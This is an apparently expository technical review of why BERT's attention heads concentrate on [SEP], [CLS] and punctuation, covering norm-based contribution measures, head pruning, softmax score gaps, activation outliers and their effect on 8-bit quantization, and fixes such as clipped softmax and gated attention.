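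By both measures, [SEP] and punctuation matter less in BERT than their raw weights suggest. The measures are not fully independent, because in long texts a short transformed vector tends to lower both. The results for [CLS] conflict. Kobayashi and colleagues found small contributions and Brunner and colleagues found little effective attention, both in pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text, while Sun and Marasović found no reduction in fine-tuned models. This conflict makes the case for a no-op weaker for [CLS] than for [SEP], though fine-tuning, padding or the different texts could explain it.

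## What remains after the residual connection and layer normalization

A layer adds the output of its heads to each token's old vector and then rescales the sum, so even a head that draws on ordinary words may change a token very little. Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2021 that, in BERT-base, an average of about 19% of a token's representation after an attention block comes from other tokens, and the rest comes from the token itself. This small share helps explain why researchers could disable many of BERT's heads with little loss. It is weaker evidence for the no-op reading because it has several possible causes.

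### Dividing layer normalization among the tokens

Kobayashi and colleagues wrote the block's output as a sum of vectors, one per token, to find each token's contribution. The residual connection is easy to include because it only adds the original vector of the token being updated to that token's own part of the sum. Layer normalization looks harder because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the parts.

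Let y be the old vector plus the twelve head outputs, and let y_1, …, y_n be the parts of y that come from each token. Then

LN(y) = g(y_1) + … + g(y_n) + β

g(y_j) = γ × (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)

Here m(y_j) is the mean of the 768 numbers in y_j, s(y) is the standard deviation of the numbers in the whole sum, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. Multiplication by γ is elementwise.

The split is exact for two reasons. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, so subtracting the mean from the total is the same as subtracting each part's own mean before adding the parts. And s(y) is a fixed number for a given token in a given text, so dividing the total by it is the same as dividing each part by it. If each part were divided by its own standard deviation instead, the parts would no longer add up to the total, and a very short vector would become about as long as any other.

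Suppose vectors have three numbers instead of 768, the token's own part is (2, −1, −1), and all other tokens together add (0, 1, −1). The sum is (2, 0, −2), with a standard deviation of about 1.63. Both parts already have a mean of zero, so layer normalization divides each by 1.63 and multiplies it by γ.

The decomposition describes the output the block produced, but it does not predict what the output would be without a particular token, because removing that token would also change s(y).

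### The context-mixing ratio

Kobayashi and colleagues compare the length of what comes from other tokens with the length of what comes from the token itself:

context-mixing ratio = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖)

The context part is the sum of g(y_j) over all other tokens. The own part, g(y_i), combines the token's old vector, carried by the residual connection, with what the heads add when the token attends to itself. The shift β belongs to neither part, so the ratio excludes it.

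In the example, the parts have lengths of 1.41 and 2.45, which gives a ratio of 37%. Dividing both by 1.63 leaves the ratio unchanged, so layer normalization can affect it only through γ and the subtraction of means. If γ were (1, 0.5, 0.5), the ratio would fall to 25%, because the context part lies entirely in the two coordinates that γ shrinks.

Kobayashi and colleagues used the same 992 Wikipedia sequences as in 2020, but masked about 12% of the tokens. They computed the ratio in five ways:

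| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors from the heads | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to supply half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

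The 97.1% mostly reflects the length of the texts. With 122 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give 99.2% to other tokens. One would expect the fall to 85.2% if much of the attention to other tokens goes to short vectors such as those of [SEP]. Cancellation between vectors could also lower the figure.

Including the residual connection makes the biggest difference. Abnar and Zuidema's earlier method treated the heads and the residual connection as contributing equally, which puts the ratio just below one half. The measured ratio is less than half that value, though it ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% for individual tokens in individual layers.

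The mixing ratio varies little across random seeds and types of text. Kobayashi and colleagues studied 32 models, 25 of them copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds. The ratio averages 17.5% across those 25, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. It stays between 18% and 19% for BERT-base on film reviews, news and sentence pairs for inference. Smaller models mix more in each layer. The ratio is 37.3% in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, and 14.9% in BERT-large, which has 24.

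A small amount of mixing in each layer can add up. If a token kept 81.2% of itself in every layer and these shares multiplied, about 8% would be left after twelve layers and about 0.7% after the 24 layers of BERT-large. This estimate is rough because vector lengths do not multiply so neatly and it leaves out the feed-forward networks. It does fit a finding by Brunner and colleagues, cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, that the original token is easy to predict from its vector inside BERT, especially in the shallower layers.

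The ratio also measures the length of vectors, not the information they carry. If [SEP] added the same long vector to every token in every text, that vector would count as context. Most of each head's bias also counts as context, because the 2021 study includes the bias in the transformed vectors and about 97% of the attention goes to other tokens.

### Why the heads add so little

At a ratio of 22.3%, the context part is about 0.29 times as long as the own part. Kobayashi and colleagues propose two causes.

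First, the transformation f shortens its input vectors, on average multiplying their length by 0.88 in BERT-base and by 0.80 in BERT-large. These estimates come from adding up f over all heads, on the simplifying assumptions that the heads share the same attention weights and that the input is random.

This can only be a small part of the explanation. If the heads added a context vector 0.88 times as long as the old vector, the ratio would still be about 47%. In RoBERTa-base, f makes its inputs 1.30 times as long, yet the ratio is lower than in BERT-base.

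The second cause is that large attention weights fall on short vectors, as the 2020 study found. This is the no-op at the scale of a whole layer, where the heads add less as they put more weight on [SEP]. But Kobayashi and colleagues do not measure how much of the shortfall this cause explains.

Averaging may also make a head's output small without any default token, since the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. One could separate this effect from that of attention to [SEP] by removing [SEP] from each head's average, scaling up the other weights so that they sum to 1 again, and measuring the output. If the output became much longer, attention to [SEP] would be a main cause of the small outputs. If it stayed about the same, averaging over words would be enough to explain them.

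Layer normalization lowers the ratio further, from 22.3% to 18.8% in BERT-base, a drop that Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to γ. In RoBERTa-large it makes almost no difference (19.8% and 19.7%).

### Which tokens draw on context

If heads contribute mainly when a token needs context, the ratio should be higher for tokens that need it more. [MASK] is the clearest case, because the model has to predict the missing word from the rest of the text. In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, the ratio is 19–30% for [MASK] and 15–20% overall. Most other tokens are already the right answer to the masked-word task, so it makes sense for the model to preserve them.

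This supports the idea behind the no-op but does not show what individual heads do. The ratio combines all twelve heads of a layer, so it could rise for [MASK] because idle heads become active or because active heads add longer vectors.

In BERT-base, context's relative contribution to the [CLS] vector peaks in the last or second-to-last layer, shortly before the vector is used for next-sentence prediction. In RoBERTa, which was not trained on that task, the contribution peaks in the first layer. It also peaks there in BERT-large, which was trained on the task, so the training task cannot be the whole explanation.

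Common words also take more from their context than rare words do. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its ratio is −0.54 in BERT-base. The effect is stronger in BERT-large and vanishes or reverses in the smaller models.

### What the feed-forward network changes

The feed-forward network after the attention block cannot take in information from other tokens, but the vector it receives is already a mixture of them, so it can change how much each one contributes.

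A simple unit in a network passes on positive numbers and blocks negative ones. BERT's units do this more smoothly. If "need" contributes 2 to the unit's input and [SEP] contributes −3, the total is −1, and the unit blocks it. Without [SEP], the 2 would get through. So a constant update that carries no information itself can still act as a threshold for other information.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended the decomposition to the feed-forward block. A non-linear unit's output does not split into a sum of its inputs' effects, so they used integrated gradients, which raises all inputs together from zero to their actual values and adds up each input's effect along the way. These shares add up exactly to the unit's output.

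They then compared token-to-token maps before and after the network, scoring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two. The change averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and was largest in layers 3 and 9 to 11. The network often strengthened links between tokens in the same word or phrase. In "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", for example, the last layer's network increased the contribution of "Tokyo" to [MASK].

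The rest of the layer removes much of this change. In most layers, the second residual connection adds a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output. The second layer normalization then shrinks a few coordinates in which that output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest γ, the change from the feed-forward network fell from 0.21 to 0.09.

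GlobEnc (Modarressi et al.) also found that a layer's two normalizations counteract each other and should be analysed together. The fall from 22.3% to 18.8% was calculated with only the first normalization, so the second may partly undo that fall.

The change scores cover all pairs of tokens, and nearly all of those are pairs of words, so the scores do not show whether the feed-forward network makes [SEP] more or less important. Unlike the 2021 study, the 2023 study lists the heads' biases separately, and this can change the contribution of [SEP] considerably.

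### Removing heads

If many heads do little, removing them should have little effect on accuracy. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the outputs of heads to zero in a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. For most heads, removing that head alone had little effect on accuracy. In any single layer, they could remove all but the best head and lose less than one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant.

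They also removed heads from the whole model, starting with the least important. They defined a head's importance as

average over examples of |head output · gradient of the loss with respect to that output|

About 40% of the heads could be removed on MNLI, up to 50% on MRPC, and up to 60% on SST-2 without a noticeable loss. Beyond those levels, performance dropped sharply.

A head whose output is always close to zero has an importance score close to zero, so this procedure removes it early. But a head with a large output also scores low if the loss is not sensitive to that output. Michel and colleagues do not report what the removed BERT heads attended to, so their results do not show how many were no-ops.

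*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita et al., 2019) pruned the encoder of an English-Russian translation model by multiplying each head's output by a gate and continuing training with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 from about 30. The heads that lasted longest had recognizable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation.

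The removed heads were not necessarily idle, because the encoder kept learning during pruning. Voita and colleagues found that some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations. An active head can also be dispensable if it is redundant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that roughly one head per feature is enough in a toy model with more heads than hidden features.

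The feed-forward networks can apparently compensate for missing heads as well. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) pruned fine-tuned BERT-base models for as long as the models kept at least 90% of their original performance. 22% of the heads remained when they pruned only heads, and 49% remained when they also pruned feed-forward networks.

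### Which heads survive

Prasanna and colleagues took the heads that survived pruning in all five fine-tuning runs for a task and sorted their attention maps into the classes from Kovaleva and colleagues. Vertical and block patterns were considerably more common in these heads than in BERT's 144 heads as a whole. This is close to the opposite of what the simplest version of the no-op reading predicts, which is that a head with a vertical stripe on [SEP] has nothing to do and should be among the first pruned. Whether a head survived was almost unrelated to whether it had a heterogeneous pattern, the class most likely to reflect linguistic structure (a correlation of 0.015).

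A head like 8-10 could explain how this fits with the no-op reading. Its attention map would show a stripe, but removing it would hurt performance because it processes the few direct objects.

That explanation works less well for a second set of maps, in which Prasanna and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector. If the update were near zero, the vertical stripes should disappear from these maps. They became less prominent overall but remained common among the surviving heads on QNLI, MRPC and QQP. The special tokens therefore seem to add sizeable vectors in some important heads, and these vectors could be either constant updates or information about the text.

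The evidence is limited because the image classifier that sorted the length-weighted maps had an F1 score of only 0.74, and the choice of surviving heads depended heavily on the random seed. Agreement between the five runs was 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because most heads had similarly low importance scores and pruning could remove almost any of them.

### Why uniform attention does so little harm

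Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by giving every token the same attention weight, 1/L in a text of L tokens, instead of setting the head's output to zero. Every task had at least one head whose disabling improved the score, and the largest gain for each task ranged from 0.1 percentage points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head helped on average. Disabling all twelve heads of the first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points, while disabling a layer lowered scores by up to 0.2 points on QNLI and MNLI.

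The gains are less impressive than they look because the largest ones come from trying many heads or layers on the same validation data. RTE's validation set also has only 277 examples, so a 3.2-point gain amounts to nine examples. The lack of harm is more puzzling, because if heads attend to [SEP] so that they add nothing, making them add an average of the whole text should hurt performance.

Kobayashi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the residual connection and layer normalization reduce the signal from the heads, but they measured the low mixing ratio with BERT's learned attention. Under uniform attention, a head no longer puts most of its weight on short vectors, so its output may be longer.

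Another explanation follows from the formula for the head's output, though none of these experiments tested it. With uniform weights, the head adds the same vector to every token in the text:

u = (f(x_1) + … + f(x_n)) / n

Let μ be the head's average transformed vector over many texts, and write each f(x_j) as μ plus a deviation d_j. Uniform attention averages these vectors, so its output u is μ plus the average deviation. If the deviations were independent and all had length D, their average would have a length of about D/√n, or one eleventh of D in a 122-token text. Most of the text-specific part would cancel, leaving an output close to μ, which is the same for every text. Uniform attention would then replace a near-zero update with a nearly constant one, which is also a kind of no-op.

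The cancellation is weaker in short texts. It is also weaker when the tokens share a topic, because their deviations then point in similar directions, and part of u would give every token information about the text as a whole. μ may also do harm, because the later layers were not trained to receive it from this head. But it shifts all tokens in the same direction, which largely preserves the differences between them. In addition, the score on a classification task changes only if the model's answer changes.

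To test this, researchers could replace the output of one head at a time and measure the loss on masked-word prediction, which responds to smaller changes than accuracy does. The expected effects depend on what the head normally does:

| Replacement for the head's output | Head with near-zero updates | Head with constant updates | Head that passes on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Almost none | Possible harm | Harm |
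| The head's own average output over many texts | Almost none | Almost none | Harm |
| μ | Harm if μ matters to later layers | Harm if μ differs much from the usual vector | Harm |
| Uniform average of the text (u) | About the same as μ | About the same as μ | About the same as μ |

The last two rows test the explanation. If u does clearly more or less harm than μ, the part of the average that varies between texts matters, and uniform attention is not just a constant update. Replacing a single head may do little harm in any row if other heads can compensate for it, so groups of heads would also need to be replaced together.

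Comparing uniform attention with a constant attention matrix could isolate the value of the default token. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaces a head's attention with such a matrix, so that, as with uniform attention, the weights no longer depend on the text. In about 40% of the heads, the matrix puts most of the weight on [CLS], [SEP] or both, so it keeps the default token. If uniform attention did more harm than the constant matrix in these heads, but not in heads without a default token, that would be good evidence that the default token keeps unwanted vectors out.

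## How softmax produces the concentration, and what happens when a head can output zero

A head that uses [SEP] as its default has to put nearly all its weight there, which softmax produces only when [SEP] scores far above every other token. Bondarenko and colleagues argued in 2023 that BERT produces such scores by developing outliers, activations far outside the usual range. When they retrained BERT with heads that could output zero without such scores, the largest activations fell by about 95% and the model's predictions were no worse. This is good evidence that the limits of softmax help cause the outliers, but less direct evidence of what the original BERT's heads do with [SEP].

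### The score gap

In the simplest case, m of the n tokens in an input are defaults, and their scores are all higher by g than the score that the other tokens share. The total weight on the defaults is then

p = m exp(g) / (m exp(g) + n − m)

Solving for g gives the gap that a head needs for a given total weight:

g = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln((n − m) / m)

For two [SEP] tokens among 128, the second term is ln 63, or about 4.1.

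| Total weight on the two [SEP] tokens | Score gap needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 8.7 |
| 99.9% | 11.0 |
| 100% | infinite |

Each tenfold cut in the weight on the other tokens requires the score gap to grow by about 2.3. How large the gap must be depends on what those tokens would add to the head's output. If their transformed vectors have length 5 and all point the same way, 10% of the weight adds a vector of length 0.5, and 1% adds one of length 0.05.

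BERT divides each dot product by 8 to get a score, so a gap of 8.7 between scores means a difference of about 70 between dot products. If the entries of the queries and keys were independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 8.7 would then practically never arise by chance, so the model must learn it during training.

### From the gap to outliers

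Bondarenko and colleagues propose that when a head should leave some tokens unchanged, it puts most of its weight on common tokens with little meaning, which can have small value vectors. In their account, this requires a large gap between the scores of those tokens and the rest. Layer normalization rescales the token vectors before the head computes its scores, so the feed-forward network of the previous layer has to output very large numbers to produce the gap. Because softmax never gives exact zeros, training keeps pushing these numbers up for as long as it runs.

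A simple calculation shows why normalization could lead to extreme values. Suppose 767 of a token's 768 coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining one has the value A. Before the learned scale and shift, layer normalization turns A into roughly

A / √(1 + A²/768)

After normalization, an outlier of 10 becomes 9.4, one of 50 becomes 24.2, and one of 1,000 becomes 27.7, which is the upper limit. Raising the outlier from 50 to 1,000 increases the normalized value by only 14%. If the next layer can use even a slightly larger normalized value, the network has to make the outlier many times larger to produce it.

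The normalization's learned scale and the query and key matrices could also magnify a moderate difference into a large gap, so the calculation does not show that outliers are unavoidable.

The last step of the chain also needs qualifying, because the pressure to widen the gap g becomes very weak as g grows, though it never disappears. The weight p on the defaults rises with g at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.01 when it is 99%, and 0.001 when it is 99.9%. The training method may make up for this. Bondarenko and colleagues used a variant of Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so small but steady gradients can still cause sizeable changes.

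### Where BERT's outliers are

Two studies from 2021 had already described the outliers. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues searched for coordinates where the normalization at the end of a layer has both an unusual scale and an unusual shift. In BERT-base, two of the 768 coordinates, numbers 308 and 381, met this criterion in at least half of the layers.

The researchers then set the scale and shift of both coordinates to zero in all twelve layers, which changes only 48 of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters. The loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, so the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 10% to 1%. Doing the same to two random coordinates gave a loss of 2.31.

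However, BERT can largely learn to do without these coordinates. Disabling them in a model already fine-tuned on MNLI lowered accuracy by 27.9 percentage points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4. In a smaller BERT that Kovaleva and colleagues trained, the unusual parameters began to emerge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the training loss started to fall.

The other study, *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021), connected the outliers to attention. It found that in head 11-6, on one MNLI input, most tokens attended to [SEP], and a few coordinates of the query and key vectors accounted for the high scores. This fits the idea that outliers create the score gap, but it is a single example.

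In 2023, the same researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, ran the validation set through it, and recorded every value in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. All of these outliers were in seven coordinates, including 308 and 381, and most were in 180 and 720. More than 97% were at a [SEP], a period or a comma. Frequency alone cannot explain this, since delimiters make up only 4 of the 12 tokens even in the umbrella example, where they are unusually common.

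The outliers are concentrated on tokens other than [CLS]. This matches the attention pattern in BERT's deep layers, which attend more to [SEP] and punctuation, but it means the finding does not support a no-op on [CLS].

Bondarenko and colleagues then looked at the attention maps and value vectors of the third head. On some inputs, it put almost all its weight on [SEP], periods and commas, whose value vectors were small, so it added very little to any token. On others, it still put much of its weight on these tokens but gave some to words, so it updated only part of the text. Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their norm-based analysis, but Bondarenko and colleagues chose this head because of outliers.

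Bondarenko and colleagues had a weak reason for choosing this head, though. They divided the 768 coordinates into twelve consecutive blocks of 64 and matched coordinate 180 to the third head because it falls in the third block. But every head's scores depend on all 768 coordinates, so an outlier in coordinate 180 can affect any head. The example shows that high weights, small values and outliers occur in the same model, but it does not establish a link between a particular outlier and a particular head.

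### Why outliers interfere with 8-bit computation

Bondarenko and colleagues work at Qualcomm AI Research, and their interest in outliers is practical. Models take up less memory and use less energy when they store and process numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32, which is called quantization. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values. The usual method spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest number in a set of activations, so the distance between neighbouring values is

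step = (largest − smallest) / 255

If all activations lie between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008. A single outlier of 50 stretches the range to 51 and the step to 0.2, which leaves only 11 values between −1 and 1. Cutting off the range at 1 would restore the precision but reduce the outlier from 50 to 1, and BERT depends on its outliers.

In the 2021 study, quantizing BERT-base's weights and activations to 8 bits cut its MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 50.3%, while quantizing only the weights lowered it to 84.6%. The researchers traced most of the loss to the sum of the feed-forward output and the residual connection. When they quantized only the activations, accuracy was 42.7%, and keeping this sum at full precision in just layers 10 and 11 raised it to 81.2%.

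### Two ways to output zero

If heads develop outliers because softmax makes it hard to output zero, making this easier should prevent them. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two changes to the attention formula, both of which require training the model from scratch.

The first, clipped softmax, stretches the ordinary softmax weight w slightly and then cuts it off at 0 and 1:

clipped weight = clip((ζ − γ) w + γ, 0, 1)

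The settings ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0 determine how far the weights stretch at either end (this γ has nothing to do with the scale in layer normalization). A weight becomes exactly zero when (ζ − γ) w + γ is zero or less, that is, when

w ≤ −γ / (ζ − γ)

The paper omits the minus sign from this threshold. For γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, the threshold is 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029. A weight below the threshold also passes back no gradient, so training stops reducing it.

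This lets a head remove all of its attention weight, not just the last few percent on the words. In a 128-token input, uniform attention gives each token a weight of about 0.008, which is well below the threshold, so the head outputs zero. The head needs no default token or score gap to do this, and it can also drop its value bias, which ordinary softmax always passes on.

The second change, gated attention, leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output for token i by a gate between 0 and 1:

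output_i = sigmoid(G(x_i)) × (α_i1 f(x_1) + … + α_in f(x_n))

Each head has its own small network G, which computes a single number from 64 of the token's coordinates. A sigmoid then maps this number to a gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.01 makes the head's output a hundred times smaller, wherever the head attends. The version with the best results on BERT adds about 3,200 parameters per layer.

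### Results for BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues trained each version of BERT-base twice on books and Wikipedia, using 128-token inputs. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures how uncertain the model is about the masked words, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4.5 corresponds to choosing among 4.5 equally likely words.

| Model | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
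|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 735 | 4.49 | 1294 |
| Clipped softmax (γ = −0.025) | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| Gated attention | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

Quantization made the ordinary model useless but did little harm to the other two, which also predicted masked words slightly better at full precision. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that this gain came from the networks learning no-ops more easily, but caution that it was not consistent across settings.

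Clipping only at the upper end did not help. With γ = 0 and ζ = 1.03, any weight above about 0.97 becomes exactly 1, but the other tokens keep positive weights. The largest activation was 741, and the 8-bit perplexity was 1469. Bondarenko and colleagues conclude that the ability to assign exact zeros is what matters.

The results for gated attention suggest a slightly different conclusion. Its softmax weights are still positive and still sum to 1, yet the outliers shrank almost as much. What the two successful changes have in common is that the head's whole output can easily be close to zero. The effect of different settings for clipped softmax (all with ζ = 1) fits this too:

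| γ | Weights that become zero | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | below 0.005 | 407 | 4.44 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | below 0.010 | 198 | 4.35 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | below 0.015 | 38.9 | 4.37 | 4.54 |
| −0.025 | below 0.024 | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| −0.04 | below 0.038 | 19.8 | 4.51 | 4.65 |

Every setting in the table allows exact zeros, but the outliers became small only when the threshold was at least about twice the even share of 0.008. At that level, a head can output zero by spreading its attention roughly evenly. In a six-layer BERT trained with inputs of 32 to 256 tokens, thresholds of about two to four times the even share reduced the outliers without worsening perplexity.

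These experiments changed only the attention formula, so they show that ordinary softmax attention helps cause BERT's outliers. If heads need to output almost nothing, that would explain the results for both clipped softmax and gated attention, which makes it a simpler explanation than blocked gradients. Clipped weights pass back no gradient, and this alone could have stopped the outliers from growing under clipped softmax, but gated attention doesn't block gradients in this way.

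The results also favour the view that heads attend to [SEP] to make a near-zero update rather than to add a fixed vector, because being able to output zero would not obviously help a head add a fixed vector. This argument is not conclusive, since a retrained model could supply the fixed vector through its other biases.

If the no-op reading is right, heads should attend less to [SEP] once they no longer need it. The main gap in the evidence is that Bondarenko and colleagues do not report average attention to [SEP] for the retrained models. They show example maps in which heads still leave some tokens nearly unchanged, now without strong outliers elsewhere in the network. Since the retrained models are different networks, their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the original BERT. Removing value vectors or whole heads from a trained model is a more direct test.

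### Shorter texts and left-to-right models

Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, repeated the experiment and also found that clipped softmax removed most of the outliers in BERT-base. But after fine-tuning, the model averaged only 68.1 on GLUE, compared with 81.7 for ordinary softmax. The better perplexity in the original study therefore does not mean that clipping is harmless.

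Liao and Monz attribute the drop in score to differences in text length. Pretraining used inputs of one fixed length, while GLUE inputs vary. With γ = −0.025, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens outputs zero. If it spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, each weight is 0.05, which clipping reduces to about 0.026, so the weights add up to 0.53. Adjusting γ to the length of the text raised the average score to 73.8, so length explains only part of the drop.

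Their results include an ordinary BERT-large whose largest activation was only 151, compared with 3,857 for their ordinary BERT-base. Quantizing this BERT-large to 8 bits raised its perplexity only from 4.84 to 5.54. They did not measure its attention to [SEP]. If it has the striped heads that Guan and colleagues found in the original BERT-large, then a model can attend heavily to default tokens without extreme outliers.

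Clipped softmax failed on OPT, a left-to-right language model that Bondarenko and colleagues trained with 125 million parameters. Perplexity rose from 15.84 with ordinary softmax to 16.29 with clipping at full precision, and from 21.18 to 37.20 in 8 bits. The clipped model also had a penalty on large normalization scales, which makes the comparison not quite fair. An ordinary model with the same penalty had a perplexity of 39.46 in 8 bits, so clipping made little difference there. Gated attention worked well, with a perplexity of 15.55 at full precision and 16.02 in 8 bits.

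Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the failure, but Liao and Monz offer one. In a left-to-right model, the tenth token can attend to only 10 tokens and the 500th to 500, so no single threshold suits both. When Liao and Monz adjusted γ to each token's position, perplexity returned to 15.86 and was 18.33 in 8 bits.

The largest activation was still 241, compared with 340 for ordinary softmax. With the setting used, a weight becomes zero only if it is below about a tenth of the even share, so a head cannot output zero by spreading its attention evenly. The outliers would therefore be expected to persist if heads need an easy way to output zero, and not just a few weights of exactly zero. The adjusted method also did worse than ordinary softmax in 8 bits on a larger OPT model with 350 million parameters.

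### Other causes of outliers

Later experiments on language models show that heavy attention to a default token and large outliers can occur separately. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 with a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1. The first token's share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%, but the large outliers remained.

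They attribute these outliers mainly to the optimizer. They measured the outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis was 140 in a model trained with Adam and about 3 in one trained with plain gradient descent. The second model also learned more slowly and had the worst final perplexity, so some of the difference may reflect how little it had learned.

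This conflicts less with the BERT results than it seems. Kaul and colleagues mainly sought to explain outliers that appear at every position in the text, and they accept that attention to the first token plausibly explains the most extreme ones, which occur at that token. BERT's outliers in layers 10 and 11 are almost all at delimiters. Adam could also contribute to the same process if it lets weak gradients from softmax keep enlarging the outliers.

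Normalization also matters. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that a redesigned layer without normalization lowers kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, varied both normalization and attention in language models with 7 billion parameters. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are in a model:

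| Model | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3818 |
| Normalization replaced by a function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 41.3% | 1884 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current token | 6.4% | 186 |

Perplexity was 10.0 or 10.1 in all four models. The second row shows that a model can have strong attention sinks without extreme activations, so the chain that Bondarenko and colleagues describe is not the only way to produce a large score gap. These models normalize before the attention heads, whereas BERT normalizes after them, so the numbers may not apply to BERT.

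Comparing the two gates helps test the no-op reading. A fixed gate can turn a head down permanently, but it cannot turn the head on for one token and off for the next. Sun and colleagues found that the sinks mostly disappeared only when the gate could respond to the current token, as one would expect if sinks serve as a fallback, which Clark and colleagues proposed for head 8-10. If sinks appeared only in useless heads, a fixed gate should have been enough to replace them.

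### An explicit option to attend to nothing

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, made the measurement that is missing for BERT. In this experiment, published in September 2026, small left-to-right language models could attend to a "phantom" token with a value vector of zero. The attention weights become

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

where b is a learned score for the phantom, one for each head. The sum stops at token i because the models are left-to-right. Any weight on the phantom adds nothing to the output. The modified softmax that Kaul and colleagues used is the special case in which b is fixed at zero.

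The phantom still needs a high score to receive most of the attention. If 128 ordinary tokens have equal scores, the phantom's score b must exceed theirs by about 9.4 for it to receive 99% of the weight. But b is a parameter of the head, so a high b doesn't require an outlier in any token.

In models with 124 million parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 6.0% to 0.5% when the phantom was available. Wang also measured the ratio of the average length of the first token's value vector to that of later tokens, which was 0.42 in the ordinary model and 0.99 in the model with the phantom. At 350 million parameters, the first token's share fell from 11% to 0.7%, and the ratio rose from 0.36 to 1.01.

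The change in the value vectors is the more telling result. The first token kept its position in both models, but its value vector was short only in the model without a phantom. This suggests that training shortened the vector so that the token could serve as a default, and it counts against the explanation that a default token's vector is short merely because of the token's frequency or position.

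Another version of the model supports this. It had no phantom, but each head could scale down a token's value vector with a gate computed from that vector. The first token was still the default and drew 7.1% of the attention. Its value vector had an ordinary length before the gate suppressed it, so the vector itself no longer had to be short.

The phantom received 31% of all attention in the 124-million-parameter model, about five times the share the first token received in the ordinary model. The ordinary model may have spread much of its unneeded attention over other tokens with short value vectors. It put 36% of its attention on the quarter of tokens with the shortest vectors, and this share fell to 20% with the phantom. If BERT does the same, measuring only attention to [SEP] would underestimate how often its heads do nothing.

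The experiment is only an analogy for BERT. The ordinary model gave 6% of its attention to its default token, while BERT's middle layers give more than half of theirs to [SEP]. [SEP] also marks the boundary between two passages, which the first token in the experiment's models does not, so some heads might keep attending to [SEP] even if they could attend to nothing.

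## Whether the special tokens carry information after all

In BERT's last layer, [CLS] collects information about the text. There is much less evidence that other tokens retrieve stored information by attending to [CLS] or [SEP]. In later models, researchers have directly altered the vectors of heavily attended tokens. They found that some of these tokens added almost nothing, while others added a sizeable vector that was much the same for every input. Adding such a vector still counts as a no-op in the looser sense, and BERT's heads may show both behaviors.

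### What [CLS] gathers and what it supplies

Clark and colleagues found that [CLS] attends about as broadly as the average token in most layers. In the last layer, however, it attends very broadly to serve next-sentence prediction.

The no-op reading, however, is about what other tokens get from attending to [CLS]. [CLS] gathers its summary in the last layer, too late for other tokens to use it, so the summary can't explain why heads in the early layers attend to [CLS].

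In the first layer, [CLS] cannot supply any information about the text. BERT's starting vector for each token is the normalized sum of learned vectors for the token, its position and its segment. [CLS] is always the first token of the first segment, so its starting vector is identical in every input. Its transformed vector in each of the twelve first-layer heads is therefore identical in every input too.

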